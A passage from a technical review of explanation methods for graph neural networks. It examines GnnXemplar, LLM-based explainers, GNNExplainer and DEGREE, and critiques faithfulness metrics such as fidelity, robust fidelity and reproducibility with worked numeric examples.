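GnnXemplar chooses exemplar nodes one at a time, always adding the one that raises coverage most, until coverage reaches 95%. If A represents nodes 1 to 6, B represents 2 to 7 and C represents 8 to 10, it picks A first and C second, because B would add only node 7. For a fixed number of exemplars, this greedy procedure provably achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

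A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short Python function. The model's prompt describes 50 nodes the exemplar represents and 50 it does not, with some of each held back for checking. The function should return "true" for the first group and "false" for the second. GnnXemplar runs the function, sends its mistakes to the model and prompts it for a revision, stopping at 95% accuracy or after five rounds. The rule for a class returns true if any of its exemplars' functions does.

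People can read and run the surrogate function, so they can count how often its output differs from the GNN's. The language model also translates the function into a sentence, which adds another step between the GNN and the reader, and the measured fidelity applies only to the function. For the class "Rule Learning" in a citation network, one function gives a paper 0.5 points for certain keywords, 0.3 if over 80% of its direct neighbours are in the class, and 0.2 if over 80% of nodes two steps away are. It returns "true" if the total reaches 0.5. The sentence mentions the keywords and "a large majority" of neighbours but leaves out the points and thresholds.

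### The re-test on node classification

Armgaan and colleagues compared GnnXemplar with GLGExplainer on eight node-classification datasets. To run GLGExplainer, they cut out each node's neighbourhood and treated it as a separate graph. GLGExplainer was designed for a different task, although Azzolin and colleagues had written that it would extend easily to other kinds of classification with a suitable local explainer.

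| Dataset | GLGExplainer's fidelity | GnnXemplar's fidelity | GnnXemplar's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora (citations) | No formula | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer (citations) | No formula | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| WikiCS (linked articles) | Out of memory | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | Out of memory | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Amazon-ratings (products) | No formula | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Questions (website users) | Out of memory | 0.92 | 0.81 |
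| Minesweeper (a grid of cells) | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes (also called BA-House) | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Armgaan and colleagues report that when GLGExplainer produced no formula, either the surrogate failed to match the GNN or the step from surrogate to formula failed. They do not separate the two cases, so the results do not show which step is less reliable.

The baseline for the GnnXemplar column is a fidelity of 0.50, which a rule would score by accepting every node. GNNInterpreter, another method in the comparison, had rules for Citeseer that did this. Their recall was 1.00 and their precision was 0.50, meaning that half of the accepted nodes were in the right class. Citeseer has six classes, so this is possible only if the test for each class used equal numbers of nodes inside and outside it.

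GnnXemplar's own figures fit this interpretation. On WikiCS, its rules accepted 58% of the nodes inside a class and, given a precision of 0.98, correctly rejected about 99% of those outside, which averages 0.78. So a fidelity of 0.78 leaves 42% of the GNN's predictions for a class without a rule that applies. (GLGExplainer's scores do not fit the same calculation, so the gap between the two methods may partly reflect how the researchers scored them.)

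### What agreement leaves open

GnnXemplar's rules have a more basic limitation, because they take the GNN's own predictions as input. In these rules, a neighbour "in the class" is one that the GNN has put there. For BA-Shapes, the rules define a roof node as one whose only neighbours are two shoulders, and a shoulder as a node with one roof neighbour, one bottom-corner neighbour and one other shoulder, plus at most two links outside the house. Each definition relies on the other. The rules can be used to check whether the GNN's labels fit together, but they don't explain how the GNN gets from a bare graph to any of those labels.

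On networks where neighbours usually share a class, a rule such as "the same class as most of its neighbours" can closely match a GNN's predictions, even if the GNN relies mainly on each node's own text. The keywords have a similar weakness. A language model could associate "inductive logic programming" with rule learning without any information from the GNN, and testing the rule on more papers shows only that the phrase correlates with the GNN's prediction.

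Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Nodes to Narratives* that an explanation based only on inputs and predictions would stay the same if another function made the same predictions in a different way. GnnXemplar partly avoids this problem because it chooses exemplars from the GNN's embeddings. Armgaan and colleagues still accept that, with access only to the embedding space, a detailed understanding of how the GNN makes decisions "remains out of reach".

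Armgaan and colleagues test GnnXemplar on new nodes but leave the graph unaltered. A stronger test would alter the inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models that explain their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. For GnnXemplar, one could take a paper that satisfies the "Rule Learning" function only through its keywords and delete those keywords, which would change the function's answer. If the GNN's answer stayed the same, the GNN was not relying on them.

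Even so, a rule that matches a GNN's predictions can reveal a pattern in its errors. In the Questions dataset, inactive users are mostly linked to active ones, yet GnnXemplar's rule for inactive users required at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. When Armgaan and colleagues examined some neighbourhoods, they found that the GNN had wrongly labelled active neighbours as inactive. The true labels would have hidden this pattern. The finding does not show that the GNN labelled a user inactive because of the neighbours, since a shared feature could have led it to the same mistake for all of them.

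### The 60-person study

Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people with a background in computing or engineering to compare five pairs of explanations. Each pair had one written explanation and one drawn as a subgraph. Participants chose the written version in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the drawing. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a question whose drawing was deliberately small and simple.

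The study measured which format people preferred. Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers, and they did not have to predict what the GNN would do, so a clear but wrong rule could have done just as well. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also left node features out of the written rules, because a drawing cannot show hundreds of numbers per node. As a result, participants did not judge the keyword rules that make GnnXemplar's explanations of citation networks readable.

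### Explanations written by language models

Language models can also grade explanations. In *LLMExplainer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 grade the subgraphs that PGExplainer proposed during training, and mixed more random noise into those with low grades. The prompt described the expected answer, for instance that the correct explanation is a circle motif. On one synthetic dataset, the AUC against the planted motif rose from 0.547 to 0.979. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but it measures plausibility, and the method improves it by giving GPT-3.5 the expected answer. If a GNN relied on something other than the motif, the grades would steer the explainer away from what the GNN used.

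LOGIC, which Baghershahi and colleagues renamed GSPELL in a later version, has a language model explain predictions directly. It works on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as papers or products. A small network called the projector converts the GNN's embedding of each node into five artificial words that Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, can take as input. The prompt includes the GNN's prediction. Llama describes each neighbour in a sentence and labels it as supporting that prediction or not. The supporting nodes form the explanation subgraph.

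The projector is another auxiliary model, and its training partly works against its purpose. One part of its loss preserves similarities between the GNN's embeddings, but another rewards artificial words that resemble the node's own text, which Llama could have read without the GNN.

Baghershahi and colleagues tested whether Llama's verdicts match the GNN by removing supporting sets of nodes, and random sets of the same size, and measuring how many percentage points the GNN's accuracy fell.

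| Dataset | Supporting nodes removed | Opposing nodes removed | Random nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 8.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Cora | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| WikiCS | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The nodes that Llama counted as supporting the GNN's prediction mattered more than random ones on all three datasets. But on Cora and WikiCS, the GNN lost more accuracy without the opposing nodes than without the supporting ones. Baghershahi and colleagues regard the figures for opposing nodes as low enough to confirm that Llama identified irrelevant nodes, but only the Amazon result fits that interpretation. The opposing sets may have been larger, which would explain part of the difference.

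The test checks only which nodes Llama chose and leaves its sentences untested. In one example, Llama describes a neighbouring product as possibly a yoga mat or a resistance band and counts it as support for "Sports & Outdoors". Removing the product can show that it affected the GNN's prediction, but not that it did so because it is fitness equipment. Baghershahi and colleagues acknowledge that the text does not trace the GNN's computation and may not reflect the true causes of its predictions.

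They also ran Llama on the nodes' text without the projected embeddings. On Cora, the nodes Llama chose preserved the GNN's prediction 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% for LOGIC, but Llama chose 3.3 nodes on average and LOGIC chose 2.1. On WikiCS, Llama again preserved more predictions with larger subgraphs. On Amazon, LOGIC preserved more (91.1% against 86.0%) with slightly smaller subgraphs. A language model can therefore score well on this measure with no information from inside the GNN.

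## Tests in which random edges score as well as explainers

A faithfulness score means little unless we know what an uninformed choice would have scored. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju make the simplest such comparison, using edges chosen at random. On average, random edges were at least as faithful as the explanations from every trained explainer tested. Either the explainers learned little about the target GNN, or the faithfulness measure does not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

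### Unfaithfulness and its bound

The score in *Probing GNN Explainers* is the unfaithfulness that the bound for Distill n' Explain limits, the average change in the target's output when the explanation serves as a mask. Besides the original node, the average covers copies with noise added to the node's features or a few of its edges rewired:

unfaithfulness = average over the original and its copies of ‖ f(G′) − f(G′ masked) ‖

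Here f gives the class probabilities and G′ is the node's neighbourhood in each version. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) without the mask and (0.8, 0.2) with it, that version adds 0.14 to the average. All versions use the same mask, so an explanation that works only on the original input scores badly. In the experiments, the mask kept the top 25% of either the node's own features or the edges that touch it.

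Each feature has a 10% chance of receiving noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is large for a citation network like Cora, where each feature is 0 or 1.

The researchers prove an upper bound on this score:

unfaithfulness ≤ γ · (1 + n)/n · ‖Δ‖

Here n is the number of copies, so the middle factor is 1.1 with ten copies. The constant γ combines the sizes of the target's weights with the steepness of its activation functions. Δ measures what the mask removes, which for a feature explainer such as GraphLIME is the discarded feature values.

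The bound on how far the output can move contains no term for how the explanation was made, so it applies to random masks as well. It can even be lower for the wrong explanation than for the right one. Suppose a node has the features 3 and 0.1, and the GNN's score is five times the second feature. Keeping only the first feature discards 0.1, which gives a bound of about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Keeping only the second discards 3, which gives a bound of about 15, even though the score doesn't change because the GNN uses only the second feature.

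### The results on nine datasets

The nine datasets are five citation or publication networks, the MUTAG molecules, and three networks of people. In the last three, the GNN predicts whether a bank customer is a good credit risk, whether a defendant on bail is likely to commit a violent crime, or whether a cardholder will pay on time. The table shows unfaithfulness (lower is better) on five of the datasets, and the average over all eight node-classification datasets.

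| Selection | German credit | Bail | Card payment | Cora | ogbn-arxiv | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.431 | 0.069 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.430 | 0.069 |
| PGExplainer | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.112 | 0.338 | 0.104 |
| GraphMask | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.111 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.283 | 0.016 | 0.413 | 0.128 |
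| GraphLIME | 0.158 | 0.191 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.260 | 0.081 |
| Random features | 0.208 | 0.312 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.529 | 0.145 |

All four explainers that use an auxiliary model scored worse on average than random edges. PGExplainer did worse than random edges on six of the eight datasets, tied on one, and did better only on ogbn-arxiv. GNNExplainer, which has no auxiliary model, scored within 0.003 of random edges on every dataset.

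In the paper's tables, random edges had the lowest score on only two of the nine datasets, bail and MUTAG, although the paper states that they did on most. GraphMask had the lowest score on two others and GraphLIME on the remaining five. On MUTAG, the gap between random edges (0.022) and GNNExplainer (0.094) is only about 1.2 standard errors.

GraphLIME also needs a different control, random features, because it selects features rather than edges. Removing three-quarters of a node's features usually changed the output more than removing three-quarters of its edges, so a comparison with random edges puts feature explainers at a disadvantage. GraphLIME beat random features on all eight datasets, though often by as little as 0.001 on the citation networks.

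### Poor explainers or an insensitive metric

The stability results suggest that some explainers were close to random. The researchers compared each node's explanation with the explanation for an altered copy of the node. Two masks that each keep a random 25% of the edges should differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the edges. Random edges had a distance of 0.375 or 0.376 on the three networks of people. GNNExplainer's distances were between 0.374 and 0.377, and PGExplainer's were between 0.364 and 0.371. After a modest change to the input, both explainers produced masks almost as different as two independent random draws. PGExplainer's result is especially surprising because a trained selector always gives the same output for the same input. Its edge scores may have been nearly tied, or the benchmark's implementation may have been poor.

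There is also good evidence against the metric, because almost any explanation looks faithful when the GNN's output barely depends on the edges that the mask removes. On German credit, an unfaithfulness of 0.049 means that dropping three-quarters of a node's edges at random moved the predicted probability by only about 3.5 percentage points. The best explainer, GraphMask, reduced this to 2.4 points. On ogbn-mag, a large publication network, every method scored 0.001 or 0.002.

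Random selections may even have an advantage over explainers. The models being explained were GraphSAGE networks, which usually average the messages from a node's neighbours. Suppose four neighbours send a 1, as evidence for the predicted class, and four send a 0, so the average is 0.5. An explainer that keeps two of the neighbours with a 1 raises the average to 1, an error of 0.5. A random pair often contains one of each, so its average error is only 0.21. Random neighbours preserve an average for the same reason that a random sample works in an opinion poll. An explainer that picks out the evidence would therefore score worse on this metric than a random selection.

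Both readings could be true at once, and this experiment cannot distinguish between them. Doing so would require checking whether the metric ranks an explanation known to be correct above a random one.

### Fragments the GNN never saw

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* reports a test of this kind for Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Both scores depend on the GNN's output for fragments of graphs, which are out-of-distribution inputs. A large drop in probability may mean that the explainer removed the evidence, or only that the GNN behaves erratically on an unfamiliar input. An autoencoder's two-dimensional map of BA-2motifs graphs placed both the motifs and the graphs with their motifs removed clearly apart from the complete graphs.

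The remedy is to make smaller changes. Let E(α, H) be a random selection that includes each edge of H with probability α. With G for the graph, S for the explanation and G∖S for the rest:

robust Fidelity+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G without E(α₁, S)) ]

robust Fidelity− = average of [ p(G) − p(S together with E(α₂, G∖S)) ]

The usual settings are α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9. Robust Fidelity+ thus removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges, and robust Fidelity− keeps the explanation and about nine-tenths of the rest. The evaluator repeats the random selection, 50 times in the paper, and averages the results. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. (The paper takes p to be the probability of the true label. To judge faithfulness, it should be the probability of the class the GNN predicted.)

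In an invented example, a GNN classifies a graph with 26 edges, six of which form a house. For graphs with at least 21 edges, the GNN gives "house" a probability of 0.95 when the house is complete and 0.05 when any of its edges is missing. Smaller graphs are unlike anything in its training data, and it gives them all 0.5.

| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
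|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six edges of the house | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Six background edges | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The ordinary scores are identical because every fragment has fewer than 21 edges. For the robust scores, nearly every altered graph stays large enough for the GNN to work normally. Removing each house edge with a 10% chance breaks the house 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of the time, which lowers the average probability by 0.42, but removing background edges leaves the house intact.

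For one graph from BA-2motifs, the paper compares the planted motif with a deliberately wrong explanation. Higher Fidelity+ and lower Fidelity− are better. The wrong explanation scored slightly better on both ordinary measures, with Fidelity+ of −0.010 against −0.012 for the motif and Fidelity− of −0.052 against −0.036. The motif scored better on both robust versions, with Fidelity+ of 0.169 against 0.009 and Fidelity− of 0.002 against 0.103.

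A broader test used planted motifs damaged by removing some edges and adding irrelevant ones. A good Fidelity+ should fall steadily as the damage increases, giving a rank correlation of −1. With a GCN as the target, ordinary Fidelity+ had correlations of 0.23 on Tree-Cycles, 0.10 on Tree-Grids and −0.19 on MUTAG. The robust version had correlations between −0.99 and −1.00 on all three.

Robust fidelity also has limits. It depends on its settings, and on Tree-Cycles the correlation changed sign once α₁ rose above 0.2. It still ignores the size of an explanation, so an explanation consisting of the whole graph gets a perfect Fidelity−. Scores for explanations of different sizes are also hard to compare. With α₁ = 0.1, a two-edge nitro group survives intact 81% of the time, but a six-edge house only 53%. And if a graph contains two houses, either of which is enough for the prediction, damaging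 one of them doesn't change the prediction.

### The case against scoring by ground truth

The correlations above assume that the planted motif is the right explanation of the GNN. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer disputed this in 2021. According to *Probing GNN Explainers*, they argued that the pattern planted in the data may not match what the GNN uses, and they built three benchmark datasets to reduce the mismatch.

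The robust-fidelity experiments contain a possible example of such a mismatch. For a GIN on Tree-Grids, both ordinary and robust Fidelity+ rose as the explanations became more damaged, with a correlation of +1.00. The researchers suggest that the GIN generalised poorly on this task. But its test accuracy was 97%, higher than the GCN's 94%, so it may instead have relied on something other than the complete grid. If so, the fidelity scores were accurate even though they did not favour the complete grid.

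The same paper reports that the usual AUC score agrees perfectly with the amount of damage, and takes this as confirmation that AUC is a correct measure. The agreement is almost automatic, because both are calculated by comparing an explanation with the planted motif, without using the GNN.

Better dataset design can make the assumption safer. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* creates each negative graph by removing one edge from every motif in a positive graph. The two classes then have the same background, so a GNN cannot use it as a shortcut. The GNN could still use the number of edges, since negative graphs have slightly fewer. A direct test on the trained GNN is still the best evidence, as in the B-XAIC benchmark, where replacing the relevant atoms destroyed the target's accuracy.

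### Removing the explanation and training again

Retraining is another way to avoid unfamiliar fragments. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-Bench*, removed each explanation from its graph, trained a new GNN on what was left and compared its accuracy with the original's:

Reproducibility− = accuracy after retraining on the remainders / accuracy of the original GNN

If the explanations contained all the evidence for the labels, this ratio should fall sharply. It stayed close to 1 for most of the seven explainers and six datasets, even without the edges the explainers ranked highest. For SubgraphX, the ratio was 0.99 on Mutagenicity after the removal of ten edges, about a third of those in an average molecule in that dataset. With ten edges removed, it was 0.92 on NCI1 (another set of molecules) and 0.86 on IMDB-B. Kosan and colleagues call the SubgraphX figures unreliable because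 they are based on few graphs.

They conclude that explainers "hardly capture the real cause of the GNN predictions". The test does not support such a strong claim, because the retrained GNN is a different model. Suppose again that nitro groups and certain carbon rings always occur together in a dataset. If the original GNN uses only the rings, a perfect explainer highlights them, but a new GNN trained without them learns to use the nitro groups and is just as accurate. Reproducibility− is then 1, even though the explanation of the original GNN was correct.

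High accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the labels can be predicted without the highlighted edges, which is evidence of redundancy in the data. Kosan and colleagues come closer to this view in their final discussion, where they distinguish explaining a model from explaining data and say that explainers capture only some of the signals.

Learning about the original GNN requires querying it. Kosan and colleagues also did this, by removing the explanation and counting how often the original's prediction changed. The share of changed predictions was low but rose as they removed more edges. Querying the original and retraining a GNN are more informative together than either test is alone. If the original changes its prediction and a retrained GNN does not, the original probably relied on the highlighted edges, while the data contained other evidence that the retrained GNN could use.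 If neither prediction changes, the explainer may have chosen badly, or the original may already have been using several sources of evidence. The test on the original still depends on how it behaves on graphs with edges removed.

Kosan and colleagues also trained new GNNs on the explanations alone. Their accuracy generally increased with explanation size but was often lower than the original GNN's. This test is also vulnerable to encoding, because a new GNN could infer the class from which edges the explainer chose.

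### Different seeds and different GNNs

Combining two of the benchmark's stability tests gives a more useful result for detecting auxiliary-model bias. In one, Kosan and colleagues ran each explainer on the same GCN with three random seeds. In the other, they compared explanations of the GCN with explanations of three other types of GNN. The figures below give the overlap between ten-edge explanations as intersection over union (IoU). RCExplainer trains a network to find edges whose removal changes the prediction.

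| Explainer | Mutagenicity: same GNN, new seed | Mutagenicity: other GNN | IMDB-B: same GNN, new seed | IMDB-B: other GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 |
| PGExplainer | 0.62–0.75 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.45–0.56 |
| RCExplainer | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |

GNNExplainer's explanations of two different GNNs were almost as similar as its explanations of the same GNN with different seeds, so a single explanation contains little that is specific to the GNN it is supposed to explain. The explanations still overlapped more than random selections would (about 0.19 for ten edges from an average Mutagenicity molecule), so they are not pure noise. PGExplainer showed a similar pattern on Mutagenicity but not on IMDB-B.

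RCExplainer's output clearly depends on the GNN. Any faithful explainer's output must, but this dependence does not prove faithfulness, because RCExplainer's network could be responding to differences in how the GNNs encode a graph rather than in the evidence they use. A small gap is also inconclusive, because GNNs trained on the same labels may rely on much the same edges.

### A score based on new kinds of graphs

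The February 2026 work on out-of-distribution generalisation scores explainers by how well they guide new GNNs. It assumes that features that cause the label should remain useful when the rest of the data changes, so a GNN that concentrates on them should do better on new kinds of graphs.

The new GNN still receives whole graphs. A penalty in its training loss discourages it from responding to nodes outside the explanation. The Explanation-Generalization Score is then the relative gain over an ordinary GNN:

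EGS = (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without × 100%

Both accuracies are measured on graphs unlike the training set, such as heavier molecules. A rise from 0.70 to 0.77 gives a score of 10%. The researchers trained 11,200 models, using eight explainers and four types of GNN. When reference explanations guided one type of GNN, the gains in the main results ranged from 0.01% to 10.6%. On MUTAG, most explainers also gave gains, but smaller ones.

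Many explainers scored exactly zero on a synthetic dataset where the motif is a triangle, but these scores are weak evidence about the explainers. The paper on generalisation attributes the zeros mainly to its own processing, which reduces each explainer's output to the most common connected pattern with at least three nodes. This pattern was often a simple path, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had no nodes to apply to.

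The positive scores also need a control, because for each set of graphs the researchers report the highest of the scores from the other three sets. Even guidance with no real effect would tend to get a positive score, since the highest of three noisy results is usually above their average. The researchers did not train any GNNs with random explanations to measure how much this choice raises the scores.

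Even with that control, EGS would not detect auxiliary-model bias, because it rewards real causes of the label whether or not the original GNN used them.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Even with a fixed GNN and no retraining, reasonable criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness correspond to Fidelity− and Fidelity+. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every feature a number. It measures how well these numbers predict the change in the score when the input changes:

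infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Their result covers explanations of models in general, but a small graph can show the disagreement. Suppose an account has edges a and b to two known fraudsters, and edge c to a newly opened account. With a, b or both, but not c, the GNN gives "fraud" a probability of 0.6. Adding c raises this to 0.9, but with c alone the probability is 0.1.

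| Explanation | Score if kept alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score if removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Edge c | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency favours a, because one link to a fraudster is enough to raise suspicion. Comprehensiveness favours c, because b can replace a but nothing can replace c.

Infidelity can disagree with both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the tests remove one edge at a time, the actual changes are 0, 0 and 0.3 for a, b and c. An explanation that assigns the edges these same values has an infidelity of 0, so infidelity favours c where sufficiency favours a. But if an explanation assigns 3 to c instead of 0.3, its infidelity rises to 2.43, far worse than the 0.03 for an explanation that assigns 0.1 to a and zero to the others. Comprehensiveness depends only on which edge ranks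 first, so it still favours the explanation that chose c.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. "Accurately reflects the model's behaviour" doesn't specify which changes to the input matter or how to combine the results, so these choices have to depend on the purpose of the explanation. A user needs comprehensiveness to find out which edge to remove to clear the account, and sufficiency to find out what would be enough to flag another account. A developer who can choose the criterion after seeing the results can often make a preferred explainer look best.

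### A procedure for detecting auxiliary-model bias

Fractional masks, cut-offs and unfamiliar fragments can all lower a faithfulness score, so a low score does not show that an auxiliary model caused the error. The steps below are for checking first whether the scores are meaningful and then where the error comes from.

1. Choose the criterion and the size of the explanations before running an explainer, and score the class that the target GNN predicted, not the true label. Criteria can reverse a ranking, and fidelity scores alone favour large explanations.

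2. If the explainer uses a surrogate, compare its outputs with the target's on the inputs that need explaining, separately for each class, and on masked versions of those inputs. For Distill n' Explain on BA-Community, the overall agreement hid mistakes on the very nodes whose predictions the copy had to explain.

3. Score uninformed selections of the same kind and size. Edge explainers need random edges as a control, and feature explainers need random features. Add a ranking based on the graph's structure alone, because walk weights outscored Distill n' Explain on all six synthetic datasets. If an explainer does not beat these controls, its score is no evidence that it learned anything about the target.

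4. Use robust fidelity alongside the ordinary scores, and repeat it with several values of α₁ and α₂. If the ranking of explainers depends on these values, unfamiliar inputs may be affecting the result.

5. Run the explainer with several seeds on the target, then on other GNNs trained for the same task. If explanations of different GNNs are as similar as explanations of one GNN, as with GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity, do not treat a single explanation as specific to the target.

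6. Train a GNN on data with a deliberate shortcut, confirm that it uses the shortcut, and check whether the explainer reveals it. Plain PGExplainer failed this test.

7. Make a realistic change to the input, such as replacing an atom, and give the result to both the target and the surrogate. If the surrogate's prediction changes and the target's does not, the surrogate relies on something that the target doesn't need. This can reveal a difference between two models that agree on every unaltered graph.

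8. A learned selector makes no predictions of its own, so compare its mask with one optimised directly on the target for the same input, using the same loss and size limit. Both masks face the same problems with fractional weights and unfamiliar graphs. If the direct mask consistently reaches a lower loss, the selector is responsible for the difference. If the losses are equal but the masks differ, the loss cannot identify which edges the target used, and only further changes to the input can.

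## Explanations made without a separate model

A developer can avoid fitting a separate model, which can misrepresent the target GNN, by explaining the trained GNN directly through its gradients or internal computation, or by building a self-explainable GNN, which produces an explanation as it makes its prediction. Neither approach imitates the target, so neither introduces distillation error. Other errors remain, because many of them come from what an explainer searches for rather than from a second network.

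### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

An edge's gradient is the rate at which the GNN's score changes as the edge's weight changes. One backward pass through the GNN gives the gradients of all edges. GNNExplainer also uses these gradients to adjust its mask over many steps. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting mask is often little more than the gradients' signs.

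The simplest case is a GNN with one linear layer that sums the messages from a node's neighbours and chooses between two classes. Its score z is a sum of one contribution per edge, and the probability of the predicted class is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). He et al. prove that, for this GNN, keeping exactly the edges with positive contributions optimises GNNExplainer's objective.

Suppose a node has four edges that contribute 3, 1, 0 and −2 to its score. The score is 2 and the probability 0.88. Dropping the −2 edge raises the score to 4 and the probability to 0.98, which cuts GNNExplainer's prediction loss from 0.13 to 0.02. The edge that contributes 0 doesn't affect the prediction, so the size penalty removes it.

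| Contribution | Gradient | Probability without the edge | GNNExplainer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.98 | 0 |

The mask gives the same weight to an edge whose removal reverses the prediction and an edge whose removal does not. It gives zero weight to both an edge that is evidence against the class and an irrelevant edge, whereas the gradients distinguish all four edges.

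A weaker result holds for deeper GNNs. If an edge's gradient stays positive at every weight between 0 and 1, the score always rises with the weight, so the best weight for that edge is 1. If the gradient stays negative, the score always falls as the weight rises, so the best weight is 0.

He and colleagues tested the one-layer case on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A linear GNN learned to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and made no mistakes. GNNExplainer's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with a mask that just marks the edges with positive gradients. (The match is this close partly because the researchers turned off the entropy penalty and chose the other settings to resemble the theory.)

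The result also suggests a way to recover the missing signs. Running GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target makes it keep the negative evidence. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. However, this requires two optimisations to obtain what a single backward pass had already provided.

On a harder task, a four-layer GNN predicted each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and the positive gradients was 0.85. The researchers then trained three types of GNN on eight real datasets and varied each edge's weight between 1 and 0. As the weights varied, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. The result for deeper GNNs therefore does not apply to graph classification, although GNNExplainer's masks still tended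 to resemble the positive gradients.

The theory applies to one edge at a time, so it understates what GNNExplainer can do. For the GNN that flags an account with an edge to either of two fraudsters, the gradients for both edges are zero on the full graph. But GNNExplainer lowers the edge weights as it searches, so it can still end up keeping one of them.

Gradients can also be misleading in a GNN with no nonlinear steps. With two layers, a message can cross an edge and come back, so the edge's weight ω enters the score twice. If this adds 4ω² to the score, the gradient at ω = 1 is 8, but removing the edge lowers the score by only 4. Giving the edge a separate weight in each layer solves the problem. The term becomes 4ω₁ω₂, each gradient is 4, and removing the edge from either layer lowers the score by 4. He et al. prove that, with separate weights, the gradient always equals this drop in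 score for linear GNNs.

Following messages layer by layer also makes it possible to search for the most important path. On the infection task, an exact search recovered 99.1% of the true infection paths. An earlier method, AMP-ave, took about as long but recovered 91.1%, because it averages over the numbers in each node's vector and so sometimes picks the wrong path. An approximation can therefore cause errors even without a separate model.

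### DEGREE divides up the forward pass

*DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) leaves the graph intact and follows the contribution of a chosen group of nodes through the GNN. It divides every number inside the network into a share from the group and a share from everything else. The group's share starts as its own node features. Message passing is a sum, so it can act on the two shares separately. *DEGREE* divides each layer's constant term between the shares in proportion to their sizes.

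ReLU is harder to divide because its output depends on the total. With g for the group's share and b for the background's, DEGREE uses this rule:

group's share after ReLU = ReLU(g)

background's share after ReLU = ReLU(g + b) − ReLU(g)

DEGREE splits each value the GNN computes into shares that always add up to that value, and the share belonging to a group of nodes at the last layer is the group's score. The method needs no training and never gives the GNN fractional edges or fragments of the graph as input.

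But the rule is a convention, and a different one would give different scores. Suppose node A sends 3 to a ReLU and node B sends −2, so the output is 1. With A as the group, A's share is 3. With B as the group, B's share is 0 and A, now the background, gets 1. B scores 0 even though it lowered the output by 2, so the score doesn't distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence, a problem GNNExplainer also has.

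DEGREE reduces this problem by scoring a group in context. It samples surrounding nodes, calculates their score with and without the group, and averages the difference. If the sample for B includes A, the score is 3 without B and 1 with it, so B correctly gets −2. Scoring in context also reveals interactions between groups. In one molecule from MUTAG, the carbon ring alone counted as evidence against mutagenicity, but the ring and an NO₂ group together were strong evidence for it.

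Feng and colleagues' main results measure plausibility, because the scores are AUCs against planted motifs and known chemical groups, although the paper presents them as evidence of faithfulness. For a GCN, DEGREE scored 0.984 on BA-Community and 0.875 on MUTAG, compared with 0.894 and 0.836 for PGExplainer. On Tree-Cycles the two scored about the same (0.958 and 0.960).

In a smaller test that bears on faithfulness, DEGREE's explanation subgraphs preserved the GCN's predictions about as well as those of GNN-LRP and SubgraphX, two other methods without auxiliary models. However, the test feeds the subgraphs to the GCN, which reintroduces the unfamiliar inputs that DEGREE avoids.

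The other test is more convincing. Feng and colleagues took half of the molecules in MUTAG, gave one random node in each a special feature value, and filled the other nodes with noise. A GCN learned to detect with 100% accuracy whether a graph contained a special node, which it could hardly do without using that node. DEGREE located the node every time. The task is easy, though, and Feng and colleagues report no results for other explainers.

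Doing without a selector is also slower when many explanations are needed. On BA-Shapes (also called BA-House), DEGREE took 0.44 seconds per explanation. PGExplainer took 117 seconds to train and then 0.014 seconds per explanation, so it is faster overall for more than about 270 explanations.

### How a self-explainable GNN predicts

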